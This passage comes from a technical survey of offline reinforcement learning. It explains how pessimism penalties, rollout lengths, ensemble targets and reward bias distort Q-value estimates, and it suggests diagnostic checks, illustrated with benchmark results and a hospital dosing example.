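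Pessimistic training can also make later learning harder. Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that if offline training leaves an action with almost no probability, the agent may seldom try it during further training online and so may never discover that it is good. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, addresses this with HiP3, a method that trains a pool of policies offline. Each policy balances predicted reward against model uncertainty differently, so the method doesn't commit to one degree of pessimism. HiP3 ranks the policies with trial runs in the new environment and keeps the best few. At every step, a bandit algorithm picks one of these based on the current state, and only the chosen policy is updated.

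After 100,000 online steps, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on tasks that matched the offline data and 77.3 on versions with altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards. The best competing method, which learned online from scratch, averaged 71.9 and 59.4. A version of HiP3 with only one policy did worse than the full version on all 12 altered tasks. On those tasks, the full version used its most frequent policy for an average of 42% of steps, so it did not rely on a single degree of pessimism.

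Other methods beat HiP3 on all three unaltered tasks when the data mixed medium and expert behaviour. Cal-QL, a descendant of CQL, scored 112.2 on the hopping robot and 109.6 on the walking robot, compared with 106.5 and 79.3 for HiP3. HiP3's performance also drops at the start of online training, then recovers. The drop does no harm with a simulated robot, but on a hospital ward it would mean worse treatment for the first patients.

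## Testing which error a trained system has, and whether its penalty is right

Published scores do not show whether a particular system needs a penalty, because methods with and without one score similarly. If a hospital's learned policy looks too good, the hospital has to find out why, since the remedy depends on the cause. The policy may have been selected because its estimated value was high by chance, or the estimate may depend on actions that are missing from the data. The most helpful experiments change one possible cause and keep everything else the same.

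### One improvement step or many

Most offline methods alternate between estimating the Q-values of the current policy and using them to improve it. After the first improvement, the policy differs from the behaviour policy, so its Q-values depend on next actions that the data may not contain. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when learning stops after one round.

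The one-step method estimates the Q-values of the behaviour policy, which requires only recorded actions. It then improves the policy once, with a penalty for departing from the data. A multi-step version repeats both stages and trains each to convergence. An iterative version alternates single small updates to the Q-values and the policy, as most published methods do. The table averages scores over D4RL's running, walking and hopping robots, with ten training runs per dataset.

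| Source of the data | One step | Several steps | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Medium and expert policies | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random policy | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Further steps did the most harm on data from a medium policy and helped on random data. Random behaviour covers many actions, which keeps the errors smaller, but it earns so little reward that its Q-values are of little use for choosing better actions. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium episodes for the running robot, the one-step method did better even with a small share of medium data.

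Rerunning a method with a single improvement step is therefore an easy test. If the result is better, the later rounds were making the policy worse, but the test doesn't show why. There may be too little data to evaluate a policy so different from the doctors', or each round may exploit the same errors as the round before.

### Valuing the same policy on fresh data

To tell these explanations apart, Brandfonbrener and colleagues saved policies at many points in the iterative training of the running robot. For each policy, they trained a Q-function from scratch on held-out data from the same behaviour policy. This Q-function had played no part in choosing the policy, so selection could not have inflated its values. To measure true values, they ran each policy in the simulator three times from each of 1,000 state-action pairs.

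The new Q-functions became less accurate as the policies moved away from the behaviour policy. That error comes from distribution shift, because it appears even when nobody reuses an estimate. But the new Q-functions did not share the upward bias of the Q-function used in training, so the extra overestimation came from reuse.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the reuse by treating errors as extra rewards. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the error that one round of bootstrapping makes at a state-action pair, and suppose the dataset fixes it. Then

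$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Each improvement moves the policy towards state-action pairs where the error $\varepsilon$ is high, and the next evaluation contains the same errors because it uses the same data. One example is a grid with one good square, worth 1, and many bad squares whose rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 recorded paths of 100 steps each, the policy was best after one improvement. Later policies drifted towards bad squares that happened to have high recorded rewards. When the behaviour policy covered the bad squares better, many improvements did far better than one.

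A hospital has no simulator to supply true values, but it can compare the training Q-function with a newly trained one for the same policy. A large gap between them suggests selection bias. Finding no gap proves little, because both networks may extrapolate to the same wrong value, as with double Q-learning.

A newer experiment also suggests that repeated evaluation does more damage than the final distance from the data. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, replaced one large policy improvement with a chain of four smaller ones, each anchored to the policy before it. Only the first and most cautious policy supplied next actions for bootstrapping, and they deployed the fourth. On nine D4RL datasets with four runs each, the chain scored 69.1 and the single step 66.6 under strong anchoring. Under weaker anchoring, the chain scored 79.9 and the single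 step scored 41.9.

The deployed policy moved further from the recorded actions than the single-step policy did, while the policy used for bootstrapping stayed closer to them. Choi and colleagues did not measure whether this made the Q-values more accurate. The gain probably doesn't come from moving the anchor, because a control in which the later policies all stayed anchored to the first one scored 0.7 points higher on average.

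### Errors that survive a held-out test

Held-out data can remove chance errors that two samples don't share, but not a mistake built into the model. Suppose past doses are spread evenly from zero to the maximum. Survival rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% at 99% of the maximum dose, then falls steadily to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data, predicts 99.5% survival at the maximum dose, where everyone dies. Its typical error over the data is only 6 percentage points. A second line fitted to separate unlimited data would be identical, so it would give the same wrong prediction.

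This example follows a construction in Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no rule could beat random assignment. Evaluation with a fitted model still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%. This doesn't show that the gains in published refugee studies are false, and one of the research groups has since supported its own with estimates that need no outcome model. But evaluation with a fitted model is common. Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 *Management Science* papers, of which 53 evaluated policies this way, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the policy.

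The recommended check is inverse propensity weighting on held-out data. Its estimates are unbiased if the treatment probabilities are known and every action the policy chooses had some chance of appearing in the records. However, the estimates can be very noisy, and few hospitals know the probabilities.

The effect of sample splitting also depends on whether the analyst fits the policy or only the outcome model on separate data. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, studied rules that treat the people with the highest predicted benefit. When the policy had already used all the data, fitting only the outcome model on separate data made the overestimate worse. Fitting the policy on one part of the data and scoring it on another cut the bias by 58% to 92% in eight simulated settings. But the resulting estimate describes policies learned from part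 of the data, and the hospital will probably use one learned from all of it. Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction*, point out a related problem in choosing between reward models, whose ranking can change after refitting on the full data.

Training-validation splits are least reliable when success is rare. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) analyses a case in which a learner needs a high-return episode in the training half to find the best policy and another in the validation half to recognise it. With three such episodes, a random split puts all three in the same half about a quarter of the time.

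### Counting the records behind the chosen actions

A count of matching records gives an early warning of poor coverage. When records have unequal weights, analysts use the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the inverse propensity weight of record $i$. If 50 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the 51 records are worth about four.

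Li tested this warning on 540 combinations of dataset, policy, budget and data-collection rule. An unreliable estimate had a smaller effective sample, relative to the number of records, than a reliable one 85% of the time. The warning was much weaker within a single dataset. Across 450 datasets with 12 candidate policies each, a smaller effective sample went with a larger error only 58% of the time. The warning also depends on accurate treatment probabilities. When Li replaced the true probabilities with the overall treatment rate, the 85% fell to 5%, so unreliable estimates usually had the larger relative effective sample.

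A low count also has no bearing on whether the action is good. It identifies where an estimate needs support from elsewhere.

### Replacing the learned model with the true one

Most methods that learn a model of the environment train the policy on short rollouts and subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain, on the theory that the model's errors cause the overestimation. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this theory by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. This removes model error, so the penalty becomes zero, and performance should improve if the theory is right.

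The table shows averages over three datasets for each robot, with six runs per dataset. MOBILE is a leading method that penalises model uncertainty. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as an alternative.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopping | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
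| Walking | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With a perfect model, MOBILE's performance collapsed on the walking robot, dropped sharply on the hopping robot, and dropped only slightly on the running robot. Model error can't have caused these drops, because the model had no error.

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the length of the rollouts, which leaves some states reachable only at the last step. They call these states *edge-of-reach*. Suppose each rollout lasts five days, and no policy can bring a patient into a certain state before day 5. That state appears in training only as the final state of a rollout, so the update for day 4 uses its Q-value, but no update ever corrects that Q-value. The policy learns to head for such states because their values can be arbitrarily high. The problem is the same as the ward's missing row, except that a whole state has no training data.

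Two further checks support this account. The simulated rewards stayed below 10, but it would have taken rewards of around $10^8$ to produce the Q-values seen in training. In a small problem where an agent moves on a two-dimensional plane, Sims and colleagues eliminated the failure by inserting the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of all states.

MOBILE's penalty therefore worked for a reason its designers did not intend. Models tend to be uncertain far from the data, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to lie. RAVL instead trains several Q-functions and bootstraps from the lowest estimate, which penalises states whose values training has not determined. Sims and colleagues caution that the models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so both errors may be present elsewhere.

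Longer rollouts, which Ni and colleagues chose for NEUBAY, are another remedy.

Even where we can't substitute the true dynamics, as in a hospital ward, we can compare Q-values with the largest possible return. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards are below 10, the return can't exceed 1,000, so any Q-value above that is an overestimate.

### An intended lower bound that comes out too high

A penalty can also have the wrong sign. Many methods train an ensemble of Q-functions and use the mean minus the standard deviation as a lower confidence bound. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compared two ways to compute this bound. With *independent targets*, each network bootstraps from its own estimates, and the method subtracts the standard deviation at the end. With *shared targets*, the method also subtracts it during training, when it computes a single target value for all the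 networks.

Suppose survival is linear in the dose, and the data include only patients who received no drug or half the maximum dose. The fitted value of the full dose is then twice the value of the half dose, minus the value of no drug. Half-dose patients finish treatment with a known result, while untreated patients go on to a later state whose value estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the networks.

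With shared targets, every network learns a value for no drug that is 0.3 below the average estimate. This tilts the line and *raises* the full dose's value by 0.3. All the networks fit the same line, so they give the full dose the same value and the final subtraction is zero. With independent targets, the average line does not tilt. The networks' values for the full dose differ by 0.3, and the lower bound is 0.3 below their average.

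A theorem by Ghasemipour and colleagues shows, for very wide networks, why a penalty computed with shared targets can become a bonus. With shared targets, the algorithm takes the standard deviation first and then passes it through the function fit and the bootstrapping, which can multiply it by a negative number. With independent targets, the algorithm passes the errors through first and takes the standard deviation last, so the penalty cannot be negative. In 221 of 1,000 random simulations with linear models, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one state-action pair.

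The choice between shared and independent targets, a difference of two lines of code, also affected benchmark results. On D4RL's robot tasks, four networks with shared lower-bound targets did worse than a single network. In the two large mazes, 64 networks with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for implicit Q-learning, while shared targets failed entirely.

Shared targets don't always fail. RAVL did well with a shared minimum, and four networks with a shared minimum matched independent ones on the D4RL robot tasks. With independent ensembles, Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes had to add a term like CQL's on narrow expert data, because the data contained no poor actions from which the networks could learn what to avoid.

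The sign is easy to check. Train a second copy without the penalty and compare the values of the actions the policy chooses. If the penalty raises some of them by more than the variation between training runs, it isn't producing a lower bound there. (CQL raises common recorded actions on purpose, so for CQL only increases at rare actions are suspicious.)

### When good records are a small share of the data

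CQL's penalty depends on proportions, which suggests CQL should perform poorly when good behaviour is rare. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) mixed random and expert records for the walking and running robots into datasets of a million records each, 50% to 90% of them random. CQL's performance fell as the random share grew.

An oversized penalty would explain this. If the expert's action makes up a tenth of a state's records instead of half, CQL's penalty on a policy that always takes that action is nine times as large.

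But the experiment changed the number of expert records as well as their proportion. Because the total stayed at a million, the expert records fell from 500,000 to 100,000, which could hurt even a method with no penalty. Expert and random robots also soon reach different states, so the proportions within a state may differ greatly from those in the whole dataset. A cleaner test would keep the number of expert records fixed, add random ones, and repeat each mixture at several values of $\alpha$.

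Zhang, Shao and colleagues proposed giving rare records more weight and not penalizing small departures from the data. Where the penalty is dropped, CQL loses its protection against sampling noise.

### Good scores from the wrong rewards

A high score does not prove that a method estimated values well. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. For many of these agents, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On several datasets, the policies trained on false rewards still performed well, and some beat policies trained on the true rewards.

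The proposed explanation is that pessimism interacts with how episodes end. A hopping robot's episode stops when it falls, so only robots that stay upright produce long records. A pessimistic learner avoids leaving the data, and it can stay within the data for long only if it doesn't fall. It therefore learns to hop even when every recorded reward is zero.

Whether pessimism discourages a fall depends on how the dataset represents the end of an episode. For the false-reward tests, the researchers removed the final transitions of the hopping and walking episodes, so a fall took the agent outside the data. The FrozenLake dataset included falls into holes as endings, and pessimism does not discourage endings that are in the data.

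The effect disappeared where the data lacked this bias. The running robot's episodes all last 1,000 steps, and training it with false rewards mostly gave results no better than imitation. The rewards also mattered more when the data was varied and came from many policies, because the learned policy could stay within the data in many ways. Results also depended on the algorithm, and CQL failed almost completely with false rewards on the walking robot.

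Li, Misra and colleagues suggest training on false rewards as a routine control. They measure a dataset's bias by dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst return obtained with false rewards. If the best possible return is 100, the measure is 5 when the worst false-reward policy earns 80 and 1 when it earns nothing. Much of the published evidence for penalties comes from D4RL's hopping and walking robots, so part of it may reflect a tendency to stay upright.

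### A policy no better than imitation

When a learned policy does no better than imitation, one obvious possible cause is excessive pessimism, and another is that the state lacks the necessary information. In *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on a task of choosing which of five models should predict whether each online student drops out. They trained an imitator, a Q-learner without a penalty and CQL at three penalty strengths on the same data. The task has one step, so bootstrapping could not affect the results.

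Always picking each student's best model would have raised accuracy by an average of 9.7 percentage points over the best single model. In the main test, every learner scored within a point of 74.8%, below the best single model's 76.2%. Removing the penalty did not help. Students with similar records had the same best model only 39% of the time, which suggests that the recorded features were not enough to identify it. The main test had 200 students, too few to detect a 1.4-point gap reliably, but the pattern also held with 2,000.

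### From observation to next check

| Observation | Likely error | Next check | What the check cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training Q-function values the policy well above a new one fitted to held-out data | Selection bias from reusing the same estimates | Stop after one improvement step and see whether the gap closes | Whether the lower value is right, since both may extrapolate in the same way |
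| The chosen actions have few records | Noise, or a value estimated without data | Refit with a different kind of model; use inverse propensity weighting if the probabilities are known | Whether the action is good or bad |
| Q-values keep growing or exceed the largest possible return | Bootstrapping from values that training never corrects | Vary the rollout length or number of improvement steps; compare values with and without the penalty | Whether values that have stopped growing rank the actions correctly |
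| The policy does no better than imitation | Too large a penalty, or too little information in the state | Lower the penalty; test whether similar cases share a best action; train on false rewards | Whether the behaviour policy was already close to the best |

A large penalty may also offset a large overestimate, so that the forecast looks reasonable while the ranking is wrong. Changing the penalty and the number of improvement steps separately can expose this, but only if something other than the Q-function measures the result. Most of the experiments above used a simulator to measure it.

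Held-out hospital records come from the same doctors as the training records, so comparing the two can't reveal the survival rate under a dose those doctors never gave, or a bias in how they chose treatments.
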